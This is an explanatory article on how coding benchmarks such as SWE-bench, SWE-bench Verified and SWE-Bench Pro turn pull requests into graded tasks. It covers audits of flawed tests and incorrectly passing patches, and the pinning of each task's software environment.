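# How Coding Benchmarks for Language Models Are Built: Repeatable Tests and Uncontaminated Tasks

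## What a coding benchmark task contains and how it is graded

A coding benchmark is a fixed collection of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well an AI language model writes software. The model writes code for each task, a program runs tests on that code, and the score is the share of tasks whose tests pass. Programming suits this measurement because solutions to even very hard problems can be easy to check by running them.

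Early benchmarks used small, self-contained problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the best known of these, HumanEval. It has 164 problems, each with a function's name and arguments, a short description of what the function should do, and an average of 7.7 tests. The model writes the body of the function, usually a few lines. Working programmers, however, spend much of their time changing large existing programs. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) built a benchmark from that kind of work. Its 2,294 tasks are real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects.

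### The parts of a task

A repository is a project's files together with the recorded history of changes to them. A commit is one entry in that history, and a programmer can restore the files to their state at any commit. A pull request is a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and, if they accept it, merge into the repository. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one part of a program and checks the result. A container is an isolated environment with its own file system, so a program inside it has the same libraries on any machine.

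A benchmark task has five parts. The instruction is the text that the model receives. In SWE-bench it comes from a GitHub issue, a ticket that reports a bug or asks for a feature. The base commit is the state of the repository just before the original developers made their change. The task image is a stored container file system that holds the repository and the software it depends on. These images are large, roughly one to ten gigabytes each according to *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, 2026), a talk about a benchmark with new tasks every month. A patch is a text file that lists which lines to remove and which to add, and the reference patch is one known to solve the task, normally the developers' own. The verifier decides whether a submitted patch passes or fails, and consists of the tests, the script that runs them and the parser that reads their output.

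The model gets only the instruction and the repository at the base commit (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). The reference patch and the new tests stay hidden. In the 2023 experiments, the model read a selection of files and wrote its patch in a single response. Evaluators now usually run the model as an agent inside the container, where software called a scaffold lets it open and edit files and run commands.

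### One task from bug report to grade

The task django__django-11099 comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The number in its name identifies the pull request that fixed the bug.

Django checks usernames against a regular expression, a pattern that a piece of text must match. The pattern was `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The `^` marks the start of the text, the square brackets list the allowed characters (letters, digits, the underscore and the symbols `.`, `@`, `+` and `-`), the `+` after the brackets allows one or more of them, and `$` marks the end. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse pointed out the little-known fact that Python's `$` also matches just before a newline at the end of the text, so Django accepted a username such as "joe" followed by a newline. The validators for ASCII and Unicode usernames both had this flaw. Grosse suggested the pattern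 `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z` for both, in which `\Z` matches only at the very end of the text.

Django's developers adopted half of the suggestion. One of them confirmed on the ticket that `^` and `\A` behave the same way in these validators, and kept `^`. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the full reference patch, which changes two lines in one file, replacing `$` with `\Z` in each.

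The developers also changed the tests. In the Linux distribution Debian's copy of Django 1.11, *test_validators.py* contains two username tests, `test_ascii_validator` and `test_unicode_validator`. Each has a list of usernames that Django should accept and a list that it should reject, and no username in either reject list contains a newline. In Debian's copy of the file from Django 4.2, both reject lists also include a username that ends with a newline. With that addition, the two tests fail on the old code and pass on the corrected code.

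SWE-bench calls tests that behave this way fail-to-pass tests. They check whether a patch does what the issue requires. The other 20 tests in the 4.2 file concern passwords. The fix does not touch password code, so they should pass both before and after it, which would make them pass-to-pass tests. Pass-to-pass tests detect patches that break something that used to work. The password tests are included because SWE-bench runs every test in each file that the developers' test changes touch, even those unrelated to the bug.

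To grade a model's patch, the SWE-bench script restores the base commit, installs the project, adds the developers' test changes, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply cleanly, the script tries once to repair its formatting. If the patch still does not apply, it scores zero. The table compares the patterns in five possible patches for the Django task with the tests in the 4.2 file.

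| Submitted change | ASCII username test | Unicode username test | Password tests | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| `\Z` in the ASCII validator only | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| `\Z` in both validators (reference patch) | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| `\A` and `\Z` in both (Grosse's suggestion) | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| `\Z` in both, but `@` and `+` no longer allowed | pass | pass | pass | pass |

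Grosse's version passes although its text differs from the reference patch, because the verifier checks only what the code does. The code in the last row is contrived, and a competent programmer would not submit it. It passes because the verifier checks only the inputs in the tests, and none of the valid usernames there contains `@` or `+`.

### The resolved rate

A patch resolves a task only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes. A test that is missing from the output counts as a failure. Write $F_i$ for the fail-to-pass tests of task $i$ and $P_i$ for its pass-to-pass tests. The grade on that task is

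$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every test in } F_i \cup P_i \text{ passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and over a benchmark of $M$ tasks

$$\text{resolved rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i .$$

In their analysis, Jimenez and colleagues call a patch "Breaking Resolved" if it fixes the issue but breaks older behaviour, and "Partially Resolved" if it fixes only part of the issue without breaking older behaviour. Both score zero, because the benchmark gives no partial credit. Claude 2, the best model in the original experiments, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

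Language models produce their output partly at random, so a model may resolve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) therefore defines a system's score using the expected value of $r_i$, its average over many attempts, rather than a single result. Evaluators approximate this with repeated runs. The SWE-rebench team runs every task five times. Results vary between these runs because the model submits a different patch each time. A verifier that gives the *same* patch different grades is a separate problem, and a fault in the benchmark.

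### How SWE-bench turned pull requests into tasks

Jimenez and colleagues built all their tasks from existing pull requests. They started from a list of the most downloaded Python packages, reasoning that popular projects have better tests and documentation. They then collected pull requests from 12 repositories and filtered them in two rounds.

| Stage | All 12 repositories | Django alone |
|---|---|---|
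| Pull requests collected | 93,139 | 16,914 |
| Merged, linked to an issue, and changing test files | 11,407 | 2,880 |
| Installed, ran, and had at least one fail-to-pass test | 2,294 | 850 |

The first round of filtering used only the text of each pull request. A script searched for phrases such as "fixes #24" to find the issue that a change resolved, and looked for file paths containing words like "test". About one pull request in eight passed. The script then made each one's edits to test files part of the verifier and used all other edits as the reference patch. For the instruction, it combined the issue's title and description with any comments posted before the pull request's first commit. It left out later comments because they might have discussed the solution.

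In the second round, the team ran each candidate's tests. It built one software environment by hand for each release version of each project, installed the repository at the base commit, added the new tests and ran them twice, first without the reference patch and then with it. The team compared the two logs to produce the two lists of tests. It dropped tasks with no fail-to-pass test, because their tests could not distinguish a fix from no fix. It also dropped tasks whose first run showed errors about missing names, which suggested that the tests relied on a function the developers had invented in their own solution, whose name a model could not guess. About one in five candidates remained, or 2.5% of the original pull requests.

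Brand and Denain note that requiring a linked issue and new tests favours small, isolated bugs. The median SWE-bench task comes from a project of about 400,000 lines, but its reference patch changes around 15 lines in a single function. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Django supplies 37% of the tasks, so the score depends heavily on how well a model handles that project.

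Using GitHub also meant that models might have seen the solutions in training. HumanEval's creators wrote their problems by hand because their models trained on a large part of GitHub, which contained solutions to many existing problems. SWE-bench takes both its problems and its solutions from GitHub. Jimenez and colleagues answered that their collection process is mostly automatic, so anyone could repeat it with pull requests newer than a given model's training data. Repeating it would produce newer tasks, but the 2,294 tasks they published stay the same, so later models may have trained on the solutions.

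### Three conditions for a meaningful score

Mistakes in these scores have consequences outside research. OpenAI describes SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that software engineers screened in 2024, as a standard metric in releases of leading models. It also says that tracking and forecasting this kind of coding ability is an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. A score that is too low can make a risky ability look further away than it is, and one that is too high can make a model look ready for work it cannot do. A small number of bad tasks can cause either problem. OpenAI reported that the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, a difference of 30 tasks out of 500.

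A score supports such decisions only if three conditions hold, and a benchmark can meet any one of them while failing the other two. First, the grade must be correct, meaning that the verifier, run as intended, passes code that does what the instruction describes and fails code that does not. Second, the same patch must get the same result on every run. Third, the model must not have known the answer beforehand.

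A repeatable grade can still be wrong. The SWE-bench task pylint-dev__pylint-4551 concerns a tool that draws diagrams of Python code but ignores the code's type information. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the developers created for their own fix and the instruction never mentions. A model that solves the problem correctly with a different function name fails with the same import error every time. The filter for missing names should have removed this task but didn't. The developers' solution is also public, so a model may have seen it before.

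A task with correct tests can still be contaminated or give unstable results. The Django task grades any likely patch correctly, but Django publishes the corrected pattern in its online source code, and OpenAI got Google's Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce the reference patch from the task's name alone. According to OpenAI, some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail spuriously depending on the operating system or Python version.

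Using new tasks addresses models' prior knowledge of solutions but does not fix grading problems. SWE-rebench takes its tasks from the previous month, so their solutions are too recent for most models to have trained on. Badertdinov describes candidate tasks whose tests require the exact wording of an error message and so reject correct patches that phrase it differently. Other tests depend on an outside service being available. In one incident, the clocks in several task images were set to dates in the 1970s, which broke tests that relied on the current time.

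## Whether passing the tests shows that the code is correct

The resolved rate is the share of patches that pass the tests, but readers usually take it as the share that are correct. The two are sure to agree only if the tasks are valid. A task is valid if the set $S$ of patches that satisfy the instruction without breaking anything else is the same as the set $A$ of patches that the verifier accepts. A correct patch that fails is a false rejection (in $S$ but not in $A$), and a wrong or incomplete patch that passes is a false acceptance (in $A$ but not in $S$).

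Tests for real software almost never meet this definition exactly. For example, the tests for Django's username bug accept a patch that also bans `@` and `+`, and anyone who can read a test file can usually write a wrong patch that passes it. Benchmark builders can at best hope that the verifier correctly grades the patches that models actually submit. Its error rates therefore depend on the models as well as the tests, so an audit's results may not hold for newer models.

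The two errors push a score in opposite directions. Let $c$ be the share of a model's patches that are correct, $r$ the share of correct patches that the verifier rejects, and $a$ the share of wrong patches that it accepts. The measured pass rate is

$$m = c(1 - r) + (1 - c)a .$$

Suppose the verifier rejects 20% of correct patches ($r$) and accepts 10% of incorrect ones ($a$). A model that correctly solves a third of the tasks then scores exactly one third, even though the verifier misgrades about 13% of its patches. A model that solves 90% scores only 73%. As models improve, false rejections lower their scores more and false acceptances raise them less.

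*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader pair of conditions. Outcome validity means that the evaluation gives a positive result if and only if the agent succeeded at the task, which is close to the definition above. Task validity means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark targets. A benchmark can lack task validity even if every grade is correct. The paper's example is τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. Some of its airline customers make impossible requests, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is that nothing changes. An agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks. A coding task also lacks task validity if the agent can look up the fix.

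They turned the two conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. Under the checklist, builders who use unit tests should have people check the tests and should measure their quality, for instance by the share of code lines that the tests run. Builders who use fuzz testing, which compares code with a trusted implementation on automatically generated inputs, should use inputs that affect the output. For example, the function relu returns zero for every negative number, so testing it only on negative inputs cannot distinguish a correct relu from code that always returns zero. Incomplete fuzz testing led KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, to overstate success by 31 percentage points. Builders still use the checklist. *Automating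 ML for Science* (2026) applies it to a new benchmark of scientific machine learning and names a missing human baseline as the main gap.

### Four flaws in tests and instructions

In its audits OpenAI sorted the faults it found into categories, and four of them cover most cases.

| Flaw | What happens | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests ("narrow") | The tests check a detail of the code that the instruction leaves open | False rejection |
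| Unstated requirements ("wide") | The tests check behaviour that the instruction does not mention | False rejection |
| Weak tests ("low-coverage") | The tests skip part of what the instruction asks for | False acceptance |
| Misleading instruction | The instruction points to behaviour that the tests contradict | Both |

The pylint task's tests are too strict because they import a function, `get_annotation`, that the task doesn't mention. The reporter wanted the diagram to show the type of a parameter written `a: str = None`. A programmer could read that type in a helper function of any name, or without one. In the error output that OpenAI reproduces, Python stops at the import, before it runs any test in the file, so even tests of old behaviour fail.

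The tests for sympy__sympy-18199 cover behavior that the instruction doesn't describe. SymPy is a Python library for algebra, and its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers $x$ such that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder on division by $p$. According to the instruction, the function misses the solution $x = 0$ when $p$ divides $a$. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 17 divides both $17^2$ and $0^5$. A correct fix adds 0 to the results in such cases. But the developers' pull request closed this issue and two others, and also made the function work when $p$ is not prime. Its tests cover all three issues, while the instruction contains the text of only one. According to OpenAI, models often implemented the described fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

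A single test can have both flaws. In scikit-learn__scikit-learn-14520, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn notices that a function ignores its `copy` parameter and asks, "Is there anything I am missing?" As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, the hidden test requires a warning that the parameter is deprecated, which the issue never requests. It also requires the exact wording the developers chose while discussing their pull request.

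Weak tests are harder to notice because nothing fails. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one in the task mwaskom__seaborn-3010, from a library for drawing charts. The task is to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its inputs `x` and `y`, and the developers' test has missing values in both. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that drops the missing values from each list separately and raises an error if the lists then differ in length. The patch passes the test, but a user with a missing value only in `x` gets an error.

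Task instructions can also be misleading. Brand and Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, found an issue that suggests raising a `FutureWarning`, a type of warning that the developers' own fix did not use. A model that follows this suggestion may fail the tests as a result.

### How engineers screened SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI and the SWE-bench team tried to remove such tasks in 2024. They drew 1,699 tasks at random from the original 2,294 and hired 93 developers with Python experience. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers then reviewed each task separately. They rated, from 0 to 3, how underspecified the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant a severe problem. OpenAI used the worst of the three ratings, so a 2 or 3 from one developer was enough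 to remove a task.

Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the sample for these and other problems. It picked 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks, keeping as many as possible of those it expected to take a developer more than an hour. With the best scaffold OpenAI tried, GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, against 16% on the original, partly because the new set had a larger share of easy tasks. But average scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as they should if the screening removed tasks that no one could fairly solve.

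Both ratings concerned false rejection, and reviewers could report tests that were too easy to pass only in a free-text field. The screening therefore gave little reason to expect fewer false acceptances in Verified than in the original. Taking the worst of three ratings also helps only if at least one reviewer notices the problem. The pylint task is in Verified, so none of its three reviewers can have given it a severe rating.

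### How many tasks reject correct code

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks: 35.5% had overly strict tests, 18.8% had unstated requirements and 5.1% had other problems.

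The 59.4% covers only the 138 audited tasks, which a strong model often failed, and false rejections are concentrated in such tasks. It comes to 82 tasks, or at least 16% of all 500, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Overly strict tests are probably rarer among those 362, because o3 passed them consistently, but weak tests could be just as common. If the 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%. In practice, a model can pass some of them by guessing what the tests require or by reproducing the developers' fix from its training data.

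Brand and Denain had estimated a much lower figure, 5% to 10%, in June 2025. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the leaderboard solved, inspected 40 of them, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark. Applying it also to tasks that only one or two of the submissions solved raises the estimate to 10%.

OpenAI's estimate is higher for two reasons that contribute about equally. OpenAI examined more hard tasks (138 against 85) and found a higher share of them flawed (59% against 35%). Applying either organization's share to the other's number of tasks gives 10% of the benchmark. A laxer standard at Epoch does not seem to explain the gap, since Brand and Denain deliberately judged strictly. They counted one task as invalid because its issue mentioned negative hours while its tests also covered negative minutes. Six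 engineers per task may find more flaws than two researchers do. OpenAI's count deserves more weight for that reason, though its own models look better if the tests are at fault.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks from more repositories, but withdrew the recommendation five months later because of a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026. An automated filter examined the 731 public tasks, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. OpenAI reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first review, AI agents ran tests and studied the repository several times for each task, and a researcher then made the final judgement. This confirmed 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%.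 OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

The two reviews disagreed most about weak tests. Engineers chose them as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. The filter may have missed other flawed tasks among the 445 it did not flag, especially those with weak tests, because a wrong patch that passes leaves no failure to investigate.

Models can pass broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, or about 587 tasks, but even by the lower count of broken tasks, at most 531 were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 that reviewers considered broken. Weak tests account for some of these passes. In others, the model's output may have matched an unstated detail by chance or because the model learned it in training. Subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100% therefore does not give a reliable ceiling for scores.

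### Datacurve's audit of individual grades

While OpenAI counted flawed tasks, Datacurve, a company with its own coding benchmark, DeepSWE, estimated how often SWE-Bench Pro gives the wrong grade. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and asked a language model to judge whether each patch solved the problem. It reported 8.5% false acceptances and 24% false rejections for SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE.

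The effect of these error rates depends on what they are percentages of. VentureBeat writes that the verifiers rejected correct implementations 24% of the time, which makes the figure a share of correct patches. Datacurve writes on its website that the verifiers "produced 8% false positives and 25% false negatives", which could equally mean shares of all attempts. The false-negative figure could also be a share of the patches that failed. The table shows how many patches would be correct under each reading if the measured pass rate were 50%.

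| The 24% is a share of | The 8.5% is a share of | Patches really correct |
|---|---|---|
| all attempts | all attempts | 65.5% |
| correct patches | wrong patches | 61.5% |
| failing patches | passing patches | 57.8% |

The published wording is ambiguous, and the size of the correction depends on which reading is right. On all three readings, SWE-Bench Pro understates how well models perform at this pass rate, though it could overstate the performance of a very weak model. On VentureBeat's reading, that happens when fewer than about 26% of a model's patches are correct, because false acceptances then outnumber false rejections.

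The audit is also less precise than its 900 patches suggest. They came from 30 attempts at each of 30 tasks, and patches for the same task tend to fail for the same reason. If the percentages are shares of all attempts, about seven tasks that rejected every correct patch could produce the whole 24%, which would be in line with OpenAI's estimate of broken tasks. The judge was a language model and can misjudge patches, particularly where an instruction is vague. Datacurve also benefits from a result in which its own benchmark does far better, even though DeepSWE is free to use under an open-source licence, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE*. OpenAI independently supports the finding that SWE-Bench Pro often rejects correct code, but the near-zero rates for DeepSWE come only from Datacurve.

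### Wrong patches that pass

A false acceptance is an incorrect patch that passes the existing tests, so finding one requires new evidence. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate additional tests. Their tool chooses the files, functions and lines where new tests belong, writes the tests there, and runs them on both the reference patch and a model's patch that passed the original tests. If the results differ, two of the researchers check by hand whether the original tests were too weak.

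They found 26 tasks in Verified with insufficient tests. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. They also found faults in the verifier's parser. When a test's name and result appeared on different lines, for instance, the parser could record a comment such as "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. Such errors affected the test lists of 271 tasks. Correcting them exposed 79 wrong passes, two of which the new tests had also caught, for a total of 169.

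The effect on any one agent was small. The top agent's score fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, a loss of seven tasks, and 11 of the 45 agents changed rank. But the method works only for tasks that at least one agent has passed, and it finds only the errors that GPT-4o's tests check for, so the true number of false acceptances is almost certainly higher.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed. When the researchers also ran the projects' other tests, 68 patches (7.8%) failed at least one of them. They ignored tests of coding style and excluded unstable tests, which they identified by running the relevant tests 20 times on the reference patch. One patch changed how Django encodes session data in an old format and failed a test of the code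 that decodes it, which was in a file the benchmark never runs.

They then used a language model to write tests that one patch passes and the other fails. These tests showed that 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%) behave differently from the reference in at least one situation. A patch can behave differently and still be correct, so they studied a sample of 77 by hand.

| Judgement | Patches out of 77 |
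|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Impossible to decide | 51 |

One of the wrong patches was for a bug in SymPy, where a check for imaginary coordinates wrongly rejected ordinary points in a certain mode. The patch switched off the check in that mode, so SymPy then accepted points with imaginary coordinates. From the sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the three agents' scores by about six points. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. That figure is far too pessimistic, but it shows how much the estimate depends on patches that nobody can classify as right or wrong.

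The undecided cases show that comparing a model's patch with the developers' fix cannot always determine whether the patch is correct. In matplotlib-25311, a plotting program crashes when it saves a figure that contains a reference to its window. The model's patch discards the reference when saving, so the reference is empty after the figure is loaded. The developers' fix lets the program look the reference up again. Both patches stop the crash, and the instruction doesn't specify what should happen after loading, so the comparison cannot show that either is wrong.

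In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues later applied strengthened tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best agents on Verified and rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. They describe the rejected patches as semantically wrong. If some of the new tests require behavior that the instruction doesn't specify, as in the matplotlib case, some of these rejections are false.

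### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

Maintainers apply a different standard from the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches approved scores 50%.

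On this scale, the models' merge rate averaged 24 points below their test score. Roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged.

That does not make half of them false acceptances, because a maintainer may decline working code that is verbose or ignores the project's conventions. METR recorded such complaints separately from failures to fix the issue and damage to other code, and only the last two make a patch wrong in the sense used here. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors can normally respond to feedback. METR does not claim that the models *could not* pass review. Its result is better evidence of how much work remains after a patch passes the benchmark than of how accurate the tests are.

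METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, and they found a valid one for only one task out of 27. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%. This result may be compatible with OpenAI's finding that most of the often-failed tasks are flawed, because the two studies counted different things. A task can have an unfair test even when the patch that failed it was wrong, and maintainers can reject a correct patch for its style. METR's result does suggest that counting flawed tasks overstates how many individual grades are wrong, at least for models up to late 2025.

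### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy for weak tests is to add more. Wang and colleagues recommend running all of a project's tests by default, except those that check only style. Grades stay comparable because every patch is run against the same fixed tests. However, more tests take longer to run and make it more likely that an unstable test will fail a good patch.

Generated tests can also reject reasonable solutions, because the reference patch decides what counts as the right result. This does no harm in the curve-fitting task, because the instruction asks for missing values to work. In the matplotlib task, a test that expects the reference to the window after loading would reject a reasonable solution that made a different choice. A builder can avoid this by adding a test only where the instruction determines the right result. Somebody has to judge that for each test, which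 was not possible in two thirds of the cases that Wang and colleagues studied.

Builders can also leave strict tests in place and add the missing details to the instruction. One sentence naming `get_annotation` and its location would make the pylint task fair. SWE-Bench Pro does this at length. Its instruction for adding Google Books as a data source to a library catalogue, reproduced in Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), runs to 6,008 characters and lists new functions and classes with their file locations. Grading stays repeatable, but the model no longer has to design the solution, and an engineer who would have organised the code differently has to follow the list. Builders can also easily miss a detail, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found.

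Another approach is to test only behaviour that a user can observe. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a working program and its documentation and asks it to build a program that behaves the same way. An AI agent generates the tests by trying many inputs. The tests run the finished program from outside, so its function names and file structure don't affect the result. The agent writing the code can also run the original to check any behaviour that the documentation leaves out. This removes most of the unfairness of unstated requirements, though an agent may lose marks for correcting a bug in the original.

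This takes a very large number of tests. *SpecFirst* (2026) counts 248,853 for the 200 programs, with a median of 770 per program. On average, the tests run 79.7% of the lines, so about a fifth of the code goes untested, and a test can run a line without checking its result. With this many tests, a correct program can also fail an all-or-nothing grade by chance. If each of 770 tests gave the right result 99.99% of the time, independently of the others, a perfect program would still fail at least one in about 7% of runs. None of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tried passed every test for any program, and the best passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs. The approach also needs an existing program to copy, so it is hard to apply to a request for something new.

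Senior SWE-Bench does the most to accommodate unusual solutions. Its version of the Google Books instruction has 639 characters and names no code. Fixed tests could hardly grade the range of designs this allows, so the benchmark adds a "validation agent". According to Snorkel AI, this agent writes new tests for each submitted solution, based on an expert's specification that the model under test never sees. The tests can use the solution's own function names.

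Grading is less repeatable when the validation agent writes new tests for each submission. Two models' patches for the same task are graded with different tests, and the same patch may get different tests if someone grades it again. A difference in score can then reflect the validation agent as well as the models. Saving the tests makes an old grade reproducible, but the next submission still needs new ones. A builder could measure the problem by grading the same patches many times and reporting how often the result changes.

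Snorkel AI also publishes a stricter score. A "basic solve" passes the fixed tests and the validation agent's tests. A "tasteful solve" must also meet several quality standards, including one that compares the patch with an expert's solution and one that limits excess code. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, GPT-5.4 scores 41.1% for basic solves and 16.8% for tasteful solves. The stricter score is closer to what METR's maintainers were judging, but the comparison with an expert's solution can again penalize a correct but unusual patch.

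## Fixing the software environment of each task

The tests that grade a patch depend on a lot of other software, and a change in any of it can change the result. A correct patch can fail because a library has the wrong version, even when the tests are faultless. Benchmark builders try to prevent this with environment pinning. For each task, they record the exact version or state of everything that can affect the tests and run the tests only under those conditions.

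| What to fix | Usual method | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Base commit | Record its identifier | The bug is already gone, or not there yet |
| Base image | Name it by content digest | The same name later refers to a different image |
| Language and system packages | Install exact versions | A test needs something missing or changed |
| Indirect dependencies | Lock file that lists every package and version | A package changes that the project never mentions |
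| Clock | Set the time zone, and a fixed date if tests need one | Certificates and test data expire |
| Locale | Set the language and text encoding | Sorting and number formats differ |
| Processor type | Build and run for one type | Compiled packages differ or do not exist |
| Network access | Apply the same rule to every grading run | Results depend on outside servers |

A base image is the file system that a task image starts from, such as a small Linux system with Python. A tag like `python:3.9` is a label that its owner can move to a newer image. A content digest is a number calculated from the image's contents, so it changes whenever the contents do. Indirect dependencies are the packages that a project's own dependencies need.

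A container image can store only part of a task's environment. A container normally takes the time from the machine it runs on, and it uses that machine's processor and operating system kernel. Builders also miss things that an image could easily store. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired edition of SWE-Bench Pro, describes a test for the access-control program Teleport that needs SoftHSM, a software imitation of a device for storing keys. SoftHSM was missing from the image, so the test runner skipped the test and the verifier scored the skip as a failure, which meant that no patch could pass.

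### Recipes and stored images

A benchmark builder can fix a task's environment by storing either the instructions for building it or the built environment itself. The instructions are usually a Dockerfile, a text file that names a base image and lists the commands to run on it. A Dockerfile is short and readable, but every new build runs the commands again and may download different packages. With a stored image, everyone reuses the result of one build.

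An invented example shows the difference. A task comes from a billing program, and its base commit dates from March 2021. The program's list of requirements has one line:

```
tabkit>=2.0
```

In March 2021, Python's installer, pip, installs tabkit 2.4, the newest version, and the tests behave as they should. When someone rebuilds the image in 2026, pip installs tabkit 5.0, whose developers have renamed a function that the billing program imports. Every test now stops at the import, and even the reference patch fails. The builder changes the requirement to `tabkit==2.4`. But tabkit 2.4 needs a package called unitext and doesn't specify a version, so pip installs the newest one, which pads text differently. One pass-to-pass test compares a printed invoice with a stored copy, and it now fails for every patch. Using the image from 2021 would have avoided both problems.

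The original SWE-bench recipes don't fix every package at an exact version. Epoch AI reproduces the setup script for one Django task, which requires `asgiref >= 3.3.2`, `argon2-cffi >= 16.1.0` and a long list of other packages. Epoch still built 2,290 of the 2,294 images. One likely reason is that the script fixes Python at version 3.6. Few packages still release versions for such an old Python, and pip skips releases that don't support it, so the versions it installs for this task have nearly stopped changing.

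Grades can change when an image is rebuilt, even if the build succeeds. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* that rebuilt images changed the result of 16 of 1,929 archived SWE-bench evaluations.

Epoch therefore put its images in a public registry, a server from which anyone can download them. The main obstacle was the images' size. Docker stores an image as a stack of layers, each containing the file changes from one instruction, and images that start with the same layers share a single copy of them. SWE-bench's recipes made little use of this sharing. For each of the 850 Django tasks, the last layer contained a separate copy of Django's repository with its history, about 330 MB in the example Epoch examined. Epoch moved that download into an earlier layer that many tasks share, which cut the last layer to 40 MB. For some tasks from the plotting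 library matplotlib, it also moved a large set of typesetting and video packages into a shared earlier layer, which cut the last layer from 1,900 MB to 110 MB.

| | Original images | Epoch's images |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (2,290 tasks) | 684 GiB | 67 GiB |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 189 GiB | 30 GiB |

With these images, Epoch ran all of SWE-bench Verified in 62 to 73 minutes, depending on the model, on one machine with 32 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. Epoch runs its evaluations on temporary cloud machines, which would otherwise have to rebuild every image each time.

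The registry does not settle everything in the table above. All its images have only the tag `latest`, so an evaluator has to record the digest to show later which image produced a score. The images are for x86_64 processors, the type in most servers. Epoch also provides 1,819 images for arm64, the type in recent Apple computers, but has not tested them.

A stored image also preserves any mistakes made in building it, and these are hard to fix without a working recipe. It makes sense to keep both the image and the recipe, and to specify exact software versions in the recipe.

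### From manual setup to agents

Setting up environments by hand, as the SWE-bench team did, is slow. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He et al., 2025) reports that the environments for SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 tasks from 11 repositories, took over 200 hours of manual work. Multi-SWE-bench, which covers several programming languages, took 68 annotators about a year. SWE-bench also uses only one environment for each release of a repository, but two commits between the same releases may need different libraries.

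Templates require fewer resources. A script looks for a familiar file and runs the standard command for it, such as `npm install` for a JavaScript project with a `package.json` file. In *Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), standard commands of this kind produced an environment ready for testing in only 67 of 334 tasks.

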